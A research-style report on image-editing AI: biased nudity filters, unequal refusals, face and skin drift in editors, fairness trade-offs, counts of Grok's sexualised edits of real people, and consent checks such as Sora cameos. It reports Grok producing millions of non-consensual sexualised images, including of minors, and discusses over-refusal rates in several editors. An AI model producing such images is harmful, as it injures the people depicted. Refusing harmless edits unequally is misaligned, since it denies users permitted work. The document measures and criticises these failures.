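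All of these rates also depend on what the grader counts as a violation. OpenAI's graders apply its content policy to a picture but can't determine whether the person in it agreed. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4o card that users may find ways to bully someone that only the victim would understand. If the colleague never agreed to appear on the beach and is appalled by the result, the test would still count the image as safe, and would probably count a refusal to make it as an over-refusal.

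## Experiments on unequal treatment of the people depicted

A system can have low overall rates of over-refusals and missed violations and still treat some of the people in its photos much worse than others. It may refuse harmless edits of some people's photos more often, so that a woman can't remove a stranger from her beach picture but her brother can remove one from his. It may miss more of the harmful edits that target some people. It may also alter some people's faces more when it makes a harmless edit, so that two colleagues ask for a new background and only one of them also gets lighter skin. Each of these three problems needs its own test, because the lightened portrait, for example, would count as a success in a test that only measures refusals.

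### Nudity filters and photos of women

Most of the evidence on unequal refusals comes from tests of nudity filters, which a service can run on uploaded photos or on finished images. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three of these filters on about 22,700 harmless photos of people, so every flag was a mistake. Some of the photos came from an automatically collected set of web images, and the rest came from MSCOCO, a collection that many vision researchers use.

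| Filter | Women, web photos | Men, web photos | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The second filter, CLIP-classifier, wrongly flagged nearly one in five web photos of women but flagged only one of 11,685 photos without people. To find out what it reacted to, Leu and colleagues hid random parts of each image and measured how the score changed. The filter reacted mostly to faces, especially women's. In one photo, it reacted mainly to a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. Many of the women in the wrongly flagged photos were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera.

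CLIP-distance, the safety check in a version of Stable Diffusion, treated women and men almost equally on the MSCOCO dataset. It flagged images of sausages and doughnuts, but its results suggest that such checks can avoid a large gap between the sexes.

All three filters flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, with the largest gap at 8.4% to 1.9%. Leu and colleagues urge caution because their collections had about eight times as many photos of lighter-skinned people. The web collection still had 1,048 photos of darker-skinned people, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. But the photos of the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as clothing or the share of women.

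A filter that rarely flags harmless photos of darker-skinned people may also miss sexual photos of them, leaving them less protected. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how often filters miss sexual images, partly because no reliable labelled collection was available and partly because downloading and keeping such images raises ethical problems.

Commercial tools seemed to have similar faults. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photos through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a "racy" score of 96% and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, scored below 22% with a bare chest and 97% when he put on a bra. The tool evidently reacted more to an item of women's clothing than to bare skin. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture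 of a breast examination as sexually explicit, with 82% confidence. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women. A few hundred photos picked by journalists can't establish the overall rates, but the bra result is hard to explain without some bias in the tool.

The gap is smaller for nudes in art. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three other filters on 3,173 artworks and counted every flag as a mistake. Two of the filters flagged female nudes more often than male ones (8.3% against 5.5%, and 7.7% against 4.5%). The third flagged about 35% of both. Of the 81 artworks that all three filters flagged, 93% showed a woman, but about 80% of the nudes in the collection were female.

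Filters may also be biased against larger bodies. Riccio and colleagues mention that older filters, which measured how much of an image was skin, could mistake images of people in bikinis for pornography, especially people with larger bodies. They cite a press report for this, and a search for a study that measured the bias found none.

All of these filters are several years old, and current services may use better ones. Women are the usual targets of sexualised edits, so a stricter filter for their photos could be defended if it caught more violations, but not if it only flagged more harmless photos, such as one of a woman eating lunch.

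### Refusals of uploaded portraits

Researchers could test directly for unequal refusals by uploading matched photos of different people to an editor, requesting the same harmless change to each and counting the refusals. A search found no published test of this kind on the leading commercial editors.

The closest study, *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), varied the request rather than the person depicted. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini on 1,002 AI-generated portraits. Each model received eight requests per portrait, one for each combination of Hispanic, Asian, Black or White with gay or straight, asking it to make the person look that way. A request counted as refused if it failed five times.

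OpenAI's model refused about 24% of the 8,016 requests, and Google's refused five requests. OpenAI's model refused more often when the request contained the word "gay" than when it contained "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black and White ones. It also sometimes refused a request and then carried out an identical one.

Someone who asks to make a classmate "look gay" may want to ridicule him, and a refusal would protect him. But refusing that request more readily than one to make him "look straight" also implies that being gay is more offensive than being straight, which was Jang's objection to OpenAI's old refusals. The pictures were stereotyped enough that a classifier could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet both models consistently declined to say from a single photo whether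 a person was gay.

The refusal rate of OpenAI's model also ranged from 17% to 30% across the three collections that supplied the portraits. So the uploaded photo seems to affect whether the model refuses, but the collections differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in refusal rates to the ethnicity of the faces.

More direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about photos instead of editing them. *VISTA* (2026) reports that Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time when the photo showed an Asian person and 49% when it showed a Middle Eastern person. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Apparent ethnicity can therefore affect refusals in some models, and a developer could test its own image editor for this in an afternoon.

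### Refusals that should protect girls

The clearest attempt to measure unequal protection concerns adultification, the tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexually mature than White girls of the same age. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) looked for this bias in image generators. They used only text prompts, so their results don't directly show how a generator treats a photo of a real girl.

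In the refusal test, researchers asked Meta's image generator for pictures of girls of various ages, described with a sexually suggestive word, and changed only the race. A safe system would refuse every such request about a child. Meta's generator refused less often for Black girls than for White or Asian girls, and the gap was largest for the youngest age.

None of the differences was statistically significant. Castleman and Korolova made as few as 15 attempts per prompt, because more attempts might have got them blocked. With 15 attempts for each group, a system could refuse all the requests about one group and only 11 of those about another, and the difference could still reasonably be put down to chance. The result is a good reason for Meta to run a larger test, but it doesn't establish that the gap exists.

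Castleman and Korolova asked four models for pictures of Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18 in dresses. They generated 360 images with each model, and 192 people judged the results. When the requested age was 18, Black girls looked 2.2 years older than White girls in images from Meta's model and 3.5 years older in images from Playground. Playground also gave Black girls more revealing clothes than White girls at every requested age. Stable Diffusion made Black girls look younger than White girls when the requested age was 10 but older when it was 18. FLUX showed no statistically significant difference.

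If photo editors share this tendency, one could make a Black fifteen-year-old look eighteen, and the safeguard that checks its output could then treat her as an adult. Age estimators already mistake girls from some regions for adults more often than girls from others, so the two errors could add up. Nobody appears to have tested whether they do.

### How editors change people's faces

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied the third kind of unfairness, in which the service carries out the edit but also changes the person. They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two sexes and six age groups. The portraits came from FairFace, a public collection of faces labeled by race, sex and age.

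The experiment used 20 editing instructions, none of which mentioned race, skin tone or sex. Ten were to show the person in an occupation, such as senior executive, surgeon, cleaner or fashion model. The other ten involved vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair, ageing thirty years or waiting where free meals are handed out. Three open-weight editors applied every instruction to each of the 84 portraits, producing 5,040 pictures.

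Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the pictures showed lighter skin than the original. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for those of East Asian people and 44% for those of White people. The next table shows how often the person's apparent race changed.

| Original portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
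| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

Averaged over the three editors, apparent race changed in about 14% of edits to Indian portraits and 1% of edits to White ones. The worst-affected group differed by editor, but all three preserved White people's appearance best. In one example, an editor turned a Black woman in her thirties into a chief executive as instructed, but also lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed her hair texture. This looks very much like the problem Bariach and colleagues had warned of, in which models push faces towards white ideals.

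Sometimes the editors returned a picture but ignored the instruction. Step1X-Edit did this in 21.6% of cases, FLUX.2-dev in 6.2% and Qwen-Image-Edit in 3.0%. When asked to show a Black man in his forties with a disability, one editor returned a nearly identical portrait. An ordinary refusal count would not include these cases either.

Seo and colleagues also report that FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit shifted people towards the stereotypical sex for an occupation in 84% and 86% of cases. This result is weak, because most of the 50 sentences contain a "he" or "she" that matches the stereotype. An editor that draws a male carpenter from such a sentence may simply be following the pronoun.

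### How far to trust the scores

Seo and colleagues used two AI models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, to compare each edited picture with the original and score it on five scales from 1 to 5. On the skin scale, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. On the race scale, 1 means no change, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as a change. When the two models' scores differed by one point or less, they averaged the scores and rounded halves up. Otherwise they used Gemini's score and marked the picture for human review.

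The rounding exaggerates the lightening, because one model's score was enough to record slight lightening but not slight darkening. Scores of 3 (no change) and 4 (slightly lighter skin) became a combined score of 4, which counts as lighter, while scores of 3 and 2 (slightly darker skin) became a 3, which counts as no change. The researchers also told both models the race of the person in the original, which could have influenced the scores.

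A check by human raters supports the differences between groups more strongly than the amount of lightening. Seo and colleagues recruited 30 people to rate 1,000 pictures, with three people rating each. For the half of the pictures that came from the main experiment, the raters' average skin score was about 3.2 for each editor, while the AI models' averages were between 3.5 and 3.6. The raters therefore saw only about a third as much lightening as the AI models did. They still saw different amounts for different races, and these differences were too large to be chance. Their scores for race change were close to those of the AI models.

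The small number of faces is a more serious limit than the scoring. Each racial group has 720 edited pictures, but they come from only 12 portraits, so one portrait with odd lighting would affect 60 of them. Each combination of race, gender and age has only one photo. The study therefore can't show whether editors treat Black women in their sixties worse than White women of that age, because any difference could be due to the two photos. It also can't show how often real users' edits lighten someone's skin, because few users ask for edits such as turning a friend into a military strategist. Simpler edits, such as making the sky greyer, may cause much less drift.

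The larger test by Nair and colleagues fills some of these gaps. It used photos of real celebrities and ordinary requests, such as a new hat or hairstyle, and its six models included a commercial editor, Google's Nano Banana. Almost all the models made more unrequested changes to dark-skinned men and to older people. Several also preserved young faces better than old ones. But only two, Qwen-Edit and Flux-Dev, were consistently worse at preserving the identity of people of a particular sex or skin tone.

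Nair and colleagues also had few people in some groups. The collection with skin-tone labels contained 16 dark-skinned men, 15 dark-skinned women and 8 older people. They also measured identity with face recognition software, which tends to make more errors with some groups than with others. Even so, two studies with different photos, requests and methods both found that editors alter some people more than others, so the pattern is unlikely to be a chance result from 84 portraits.

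### Describing the face to the editor

As a simple remedy, Seo and colleagues had Gemini describe the person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features, and put the description before the user's instruction. For one Black woman, the added text was an instruction to keep her deep brown skin with warm undertones, round face, broad nose, full lips and braided hair. The descriptions left out racial labels, which might have triggered stereotypes.

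The researchers repeated 500 of the edits this way. They report the effect on race change in detail for FLUX.2-dev, which had altered people most. Its average score fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for White ones. These numbers can't all be right. The reported drops average 0.87 points across the seven groups, but the editor's average score was only 1.62 before the change, on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the human raters also saw less unwanted change when the editor had a description.

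The remedy lowered the editors' score for carrying out the instruction by 0.43 points on average, perhaps because an editor that preserves the face also changes less of the rest of the picture. Seo and colleagues don't want users to have to write such descriptions, since the burden would fall mainly on the people whose faces the editors change most. A service could add the text automatically, as in the experiment, but training the editor to preserve faces would be better.

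### Why the three kinds of fairness conflict

In practice, a service may be unable to provide equal refusals, equal protection and equal preservation of everyone's face at the same time, though it would be natural to demand all three.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests to edit photos of women and 10,000 to edit photos of men. Of the requests about women, 200 are for a sexualised image, compared with 20 of those about men. Its filter is equally accurate for both sexes, catching 90% of the sexualised requests and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. The service then refuses 376 requests about women and 218 about men, or 3.8% and 2.2%.

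The filter in this example has no bias, but it still refuses more requests involving photos of women. To equalise the totals, the service would have to refuse another 158 harmless requests about men, which would help nobody, or loosen the filter for women and miss more sexualised images of them. Fairness researchers call making one group worse off to achieve equality "levelling down", and Castleman and Korolova raise the same worry about image generators. Harm is also unequal despite equal miss rates, since the filter misses 20 sexualised images of women and 2 of men.

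The share of harmless requests that the service refuses is a better measure of unequal refusals, and here it is 2% for both sexes. But keeping this share equal can conflict with protecting both groups equally if the filter is less accurate for one of them. Suppose groups A and B each send 9,900 harmless requests and 100 sexualised ones, and the filter separates the two types less well for group B (a d′ of 2.5 instead of 3.3). The service can choose between two thresholds for group B.

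| Aim | Sexualised requests missed, A | Missed, B | Harmless requests refused, A | Refused, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal refusals of harmless requests | 10 | 33 | 198 | 198 |
| Equal misses | 10 | 10 | 198 | about 1,100 |

Group B gets either three times as many missed violations or more than five times as many over-refusals.

A service could check each edited portrait and discard any in which the person's apparent race had changed. At the average rates in Seo and colleagues' experiment, it would discard about 1% of edits to White portraits and 14% of edits to Indian ones. The portraits that reached users would be equally faithful, but people editing photos of Indian friends would have far more edits discarded.

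Preserving faces better can also make a missed violation worse, because a fake nude harms the woman in the photo more if it still looks like her. If a developer fixed the drift in group B's faces but not the weak filter, the 33 missed images would become more recognisable.

All of these conflicts except the one over total refusals would disappear if the filter and the editor worked as well for group B as for group A. Until they do, the right priority probably depends on the edit. For sexualised images, equalising misses should come first, because a refusal leaves the user without a picture, while a miss can do lasting harm to the person depicted. For a new background or a party hat, there is little harmful content for the filter to miss, so it makes more sense to equalise refusals and keep each person's face unchanged.

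## Measurements of Grok's public image edits

Laboratory tests can measure how often a generator makes a forbidden image on request, but not how often people request one. Usually only the company running the service knows that. Grok was an exception in the winter of 2025–26 because its X account posted edited photos publicly, so outsiders could count them.

### Editing photos in public replies

On X, anyone could reply to a post, tag Grok's account and ask it to change the photo in the post. The account then published the result in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues explain why this made abuse easier. Previously, someone who wanted a sexualised picture of a real person had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private and publish it elsewhere. On X, the photo was often already there, and Grok's account published the image for them.

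Users had been asking Grok to undress people for months before such requests surged in the last days of December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge to 29 December, shortly after Elon Musk announced a feature for editing any posted image with one click. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

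*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European research group AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those were to somebody else's post. At least a quarter of the posts were image requests, but others were questions, so these figures don't give the exact share of edits that changed another person's photo. In one thread, a teenager posted a photo of herself and asked for a harmless edit. Other users then asked in the replies for sexualised and degrading versions, which she had not agreed to, and Grok made them.

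X first limited image requests made by tagging Grok's account to paying subscribers, starting on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). When a Reuters reporter asked for a picture of himself in a bikini, the account replied that he needed a subscription, according to RNZ's *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026). Gold, reporting for CNN, found that the limit applied only to tagging, so anyone could still use the edit button on a posted image, or Grok's free website and app.

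On 14 January, X then blocked edits that put real people in bikinis and other revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the block also applied to subscribers. X promised a separate block on generating such images of real people, but only in countries where the images are illegal.

### The counts for early January

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over earlier research on X, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X from 29 December to 8 January. An AI model, which Red Hot Cyber identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images of people. That share implies about 3 million such images over the whole period, or 190 a minute.

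With a sample this large, chance matters very little. For a share p in a sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the 65%, that comes to 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way.

The classifier's mistakes could affect the estimate ten times as much. The group reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). If recall was perfect, precision was about 90%, so the classifier flagged too many images and the true number is about 2.7 million. If precision was perfect, recall was about 90%, so the classifier missed some images and the true number is about 3.3 million. Both calculations assume the classifier did as well on the sample as in the accuracy test.

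The definition of "sexualised" matters more than either kind of error. It covers sexual positions and situations and images of sexual fluids, but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. If a woman posted a photo of herself in a swimsuit and asked Grok for a bluer sky, the result would count. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photos, so they say they couldn't assess whether the people shown had consented or whether the original image was already sexualised. They also couldn't separate edited photos from images generated from text alone, some of which may not show real people. Three million is a fairly solid estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made, but the number that were edits of photos of people who hadn't consented is unknown.

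The estimate for children rests on 101 images, or 0.5% of the sample. An AI-assisted search found candidates, and people then checked that the person shown was clearly under 18. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of 23,338 images, with a 95% interval from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the central estimate, not the lower bound, and the group counted sexualised images by a definition that includes swimwear, which is broader than most legal definitions of abuse material. The estimate may also be too low, because requiring that a person be clearly under 18 leaves out many older teenagers. Even the lower end of the range means more than 1,700 such images a day, so these problems don't change the main finding.

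Conger and colleagues got a lower total because they counted only women. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January.

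The 1.8 million figure leaves out men, but that explains only part of the gap between it and the 3 million. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, showed women. If the same share applied to the 3 million, about 2.4 million of them showed women. The campaign group's two extra days added only about 200,000 images of any kind. Most of the remaining difference is probably because the two teams' software differed in what it counted as sexual.

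The New York Times also found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, so its output rose about fourteenfold. This baseline covers all images, not just sexualised ones. It includes 29 and 30 December, when the surge may already have begun, so the increase over an ordinary week was probably larger.

### A stricter count for February and March

Fontana and colleagues studied the period after both restrictions. At random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026, they visited the page that lists Grok's replies and saved the newest conversations, about 2 million in all. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

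An open model, Qwen3.5, examined the text and images of each conversation. It flagged 2,643 in which a user appeared to ask for an intimate image of a real person and Grok appeared to provide one. One researcher reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all conversations examined. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the photo. Excluding those leaves 1,469, or 2.94%.

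The range from 2.94% to 3.05% therefore reflects a question about consent rather than a margin of error. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of a request is only a proxy for consent, since someone who writes "her" may have her permission and someone who writes "me" may be lying. Even so, the wording is closer to a measure of consent than anything in the January counts, which ignored the requests.

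To validate the model, three researchers labelled 200 conversations, 100 that it had flagged and 100 that it hadn't. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's recall was about 98% against their majority verdict, and Fontana and colleagues conclude that it probably missed few cases.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because flagged conversations made up half of the test set but only about 5% of the full collection. A recall of 98% appears to mean one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the test set. If 1% of the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full collection were also misses, the researchers overlooked about 470 cases, and the true rate was about 4%. One miss in 100 is also compatible with a miss rate of 5%, which would put the true rate at nearly 8%.

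The true rate could also be higher because 1,436 conversations had missing images. Users may have deleted those images or X may have removed them, and both are more likely for abusive images than for harmless ones. If every missing image had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.8% instead of about 3%. The 3% figure could instead be too high, because a single reviewer made the final decisions using their own judgment of what counts as intimate. On balance, "at least 3%" is probably a better summary than "about 3%".

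All the confirmed cases of abuse came from 839 of the 19,998 users who asked for images. Of these, 170 were responsible for more than one case and together accounted for 56% of the total. Nine users accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each. Suspending repeat offenders could therefore have prevented many cases, though the other 669 users had only one case each.

### Why 65% and 3% can both be right

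The two studies measured different things, so their headline figures don't show that one of them was badly wrong or that the restrictions eliminated 95% of the abuse.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Material examined | 20,000 images | 525,000 images | 50,041 conversations |
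| What counted | Any photorealistic person in a sexual scene, underwear or swimwear | Sexualised image of a woman | User asked for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok made it |
| Consent | Not assessed | Not assessed | Judged from the wording of the request |
| Result | 65% | At least 41% | 2.94–3.05% |

A few hypothetical requests show how much the definitions matter. The picture of the woman who asked for a bluer sky would count in January but not in March, because she didn't ask for anything intimate. A picture of a fictional model in lingerie would also count only in January. If a man asked Grok to unbutton a colleague's blouse slightly, the picture might count in March, because he asked to sexualise a real person, but perhaps not in January, because she would still be wearing ordinary clothes.

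The samples also differed, because the January counts cover images, while the March count covers conversations, which can contain several images. The mix of users had changed too. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, reports that users with verified accounts made 22% of the images before the subscription rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

The best evidence of a real change is in the same brief, where AI Forensics reported the same measure before and after the first restriction. Around half of the images in its sample from the last week of December showed people in minimal attire, compared with fewer than 10% on 13–14 January. If the campaign group's 65% had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been 12% or less by mid-January. Much of the difference between 65% and 3% is therefore probably a real decline, and the stricter definition could account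 for most of the rest. An exact split would require applying one definition to both periods.

### Who appears in the edits

The studies found that most of the people in these pictures were women. Fontana and colleagues found that 80.9% of the people shown in their confirmed cases were feminine-presenting, almost the same as Bouchaud's 81%. They used a model to make these judgements, which matched those of human reviewers 99.5% of the time. CIR's *Grok'd*, a quick analysis of 1,625 abusive requests from early January, found that 72% concerned images of women. Nearly all of the requests about women were sexual, compared with about two thirds of those about men.

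Bouchaud found that women appeared in 74% of images that showed a person. If each picture shows one person, this and the 81% together imply that around 60% of Grok's pictures of women and 40% of its pictures of men showed minimal attire. Most of the imbalance therefore came from users choosing more photos of women, and less of it from what they asked Grok to do with the photos.

In 85.9% of the confirmed cases from February and March, the user targeted a single person. Fontana and colleagues classed 25.1% of the people targeted as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities, 22.7% as private individuals and 5.3% as politicians. They classed the rest as adult performers or "other".

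The 22.7% figure is much less reliable than the figure for women. The model assigned the right role to only 52% of the people in a test sample, and human reviewers often disagreed about roles too, with a kappa of 0.44. For example, a woman with a few thousand followers could reasonably be classed as either a content creator or a private person. Fontana and colleagues call the estimate conservative because some people in other categories may be private. But some people labeled private may also belong in other categories, so the true share could be well above or below 22.7%.

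Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found a larger share of non-celebrities on 4chan's board for requesting sexual images than on X. Of the 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos they identified from late January to early March 2026, 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. Their classifier was right for 88 of 100 test images. The difference from X makes sense, since people go to the board with photos of someone they know, whereas the photos at hand on X are often ones that well-known people have posted.

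Fontana and colleagues labelled 29% of the people targeted on X as celebrities or politicians. Even if that figure is some way off, a safeguard that works by recognising celebrities would have left out most of those targeted, so it could not have been the main defence against this kind of abuse.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The number of public images clearly fell. Conger and colleagues report that the subscription rule reduced it significantly, and later data fit that. At least a quarter of the posts tagging Grok in late December asked for an image, but Grok generated one in 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts requests and the second counts images, but that mismatch is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

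It is less clear which restriction helped, or how much. If subscribers had carried on as before, the subscription rule would have cut the number of images by about 78%. It would have reduced the share showing minimal attire from half to under 10% only if subscribers wanted different pictures from everyone else, which suggests that the filters changed too. But AI Forensics measured the fall on 13–14 January, just as X was announcing its clothing restriction, so X may have tightened its filters earlier without saying so. Some users may also have lost interest or been put off by the public anger.

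The block on revealing clothing was incomplete. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that users could still get such edits. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In February and March, only 5.2% of Fontana and colleagues' confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, while 54.1% involved some kind of sexualised outfit (the categories overlap). These findings would fit a filter that blocked the garment X had named but missed many others, though without figures from before the restriction, that explanation is a guess.

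Abuse also continued throughout the five weeks of the study. Confirmed cases made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations on most days and peaked slightly above 6%. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rate had risen or fallen, because the whole study took place after the restrictions. The number of cases is still a problem for X, because a sample of the account's public replies contained about 1,500 intimate edits.

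The public counts don't include Grok's own website and app, where the restrictions did not apply. In mid-January, several news organisations found that these still produced photorealistic nudes of real people, according to Futurism. Reuters reporters tested Grok on photos of themselves and one another on 14–16 and 27–28 January, and it produced most of the sexualised edits they asked for. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that in 17 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person. It also reports that they sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined every time. Developers can evidently use current technology to make chatbots refuse these requests, at least when the user admits that the person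 hasn't consented.

After the restrictions, Grok's public account produced far fewer sexualised images, but it did not stop sexualising real people. There is no good evidence on whether the restrictions worked for Grok as a whole, because some users may have moved from public replies to the app, where nobody outside the company can count the images they make.

xAI has said little about these measurements. It replied "Legacy Media Lies" to Reuters' questions in January and again when asked about the later tests. X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times. On X, the company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

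X gave a fuller reply in November 2026, after Virginia and Oregon had sued. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the statement in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. X called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that the people who tried to make it had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", which the company had "acted promptly" to tighten. The claim about circumvention may be true of the most explicit material. It doesn't fit the pictures from late December, some of which showed girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, because AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to produce sexualised images.

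X holds the data that would settle most of these questions, including the deleted images, the private requests and the rates before and after each restriction. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for public data under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X declined. They instead collected the conversations through ten of their own accounts, and they acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

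## How consent checks have worked in practice

The companies behind Grok had no process for checking consent, so researchers who counted its edits had to infer consent from words such as "me" and "her". Other services have collected more evidence of consent. OpenAI's video app Sora at first let people appear only after they had recorded themselves, and later also accepted a user's word that the people in a photo had agreed. Meta briefly treated a public Instagram account as permission.

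### What each signal proves

A consent signal is anything a system treats as evidence that the person depicted agrees or objects to the use of their likeness. The table compares six signals.

| Consent signal | What it proves | Who has to act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The user claimed to have permission | The user | The user lies or is mistaken |
| Live enrolment | The person at the camera agreed to some use of their face | The person depicted | They agreed to appear, but not in this scene |
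| Account setting | The account holder chose the setting or never changed it | Whoever dislikes the default | The holder doesn't know about it, or the photos show other people |
| Opt-out list | Someone objected | The person who objects, or their family | The system doesn't recognise them in a photo |
| Machine-readable mark | Whoever marked the file set a condition on its use | Whoever shares the photo | The editing software ignores the mark |
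| Protective change to the pixels | Whoever changed the file wanted to prevent edits | Whoever shares the photo | Ordinary processing weakens it, or an unprotected copy exists |

Live enrolment gives the best evidence of agreement because the person has to be in front of the camera. An attestation is weaker evidence because a user can falsely claim to have the person's consent with one click.

How a service treats people who have neither agreed nor objected matters at least as much. If it requires enrolment, it can block photorealistic images of everyone who hasn't enrolled, so for most uploads it only has to detect that the photo shows a person. A service with an opt-out list also has to match the face against that list. Requiring agreement in advance is therefore easier to enforce, though it also blocks portraits of people who have died and can't enrol, such as a user's grandmother.

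### Sora's cameos

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 with a feature called cameos, which it later renamed "characters". (Cameo, a celebrity-video company, had sued OpenAI over the name, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*.) OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) explains that users enrolled by making a short video-and-audio recording in the app to verify their identity and capture their likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that they had to follow a series of instructions meant to prevent impersonation, which someone with only a photo of a former partner could not do on that person's behalf.

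Sora let users decide who could put them in a video. An unofficial copy of *Characters*, OpenAI's page about the feature, lists four choices: only the user, people the user approves, mutual followers, or everyone. Sora notified users when somebody used their cameo. Users could see and delete any video that contained it, including drafts the maker had not published, and could withdraw permission at any time.

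Letting people see unshared drafts that depict them is an unusually strong protection. With most consent checks, once the user has permission, the person depicted learns about a picture only if someone shares it. On Sora, a user who made a cruel video of a friend had to expect her to see it even if he never shared it. That probably discouraged some people from making such videos, though OpenAI has published no figures on this.

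The system also depended on Sora blocking the likeness of anyone who hadn't enrolled. At launch, OpenAI did not accept uploaded images of photorealistic people, so a false claim of consent would not have helped the former partner. Its interface for outside developers had no cameo feature and, according to rules quoted in *Sora 2 API*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, rejected any input image with a human face. The block was weaker for celebrities such as Bryan Cranston, whom the model could draw without an uploaded photo.

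### Agreeing to appear but not to the scene

One writer let anyone on Sora use her cameo, then found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of videos of women with large pregnant bellies, and she recognised it as fetish content. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted her account on his blog, called the problem intractable because there are so many fetishes that he found it hard to imagine a classifier that could protect people from all of them.

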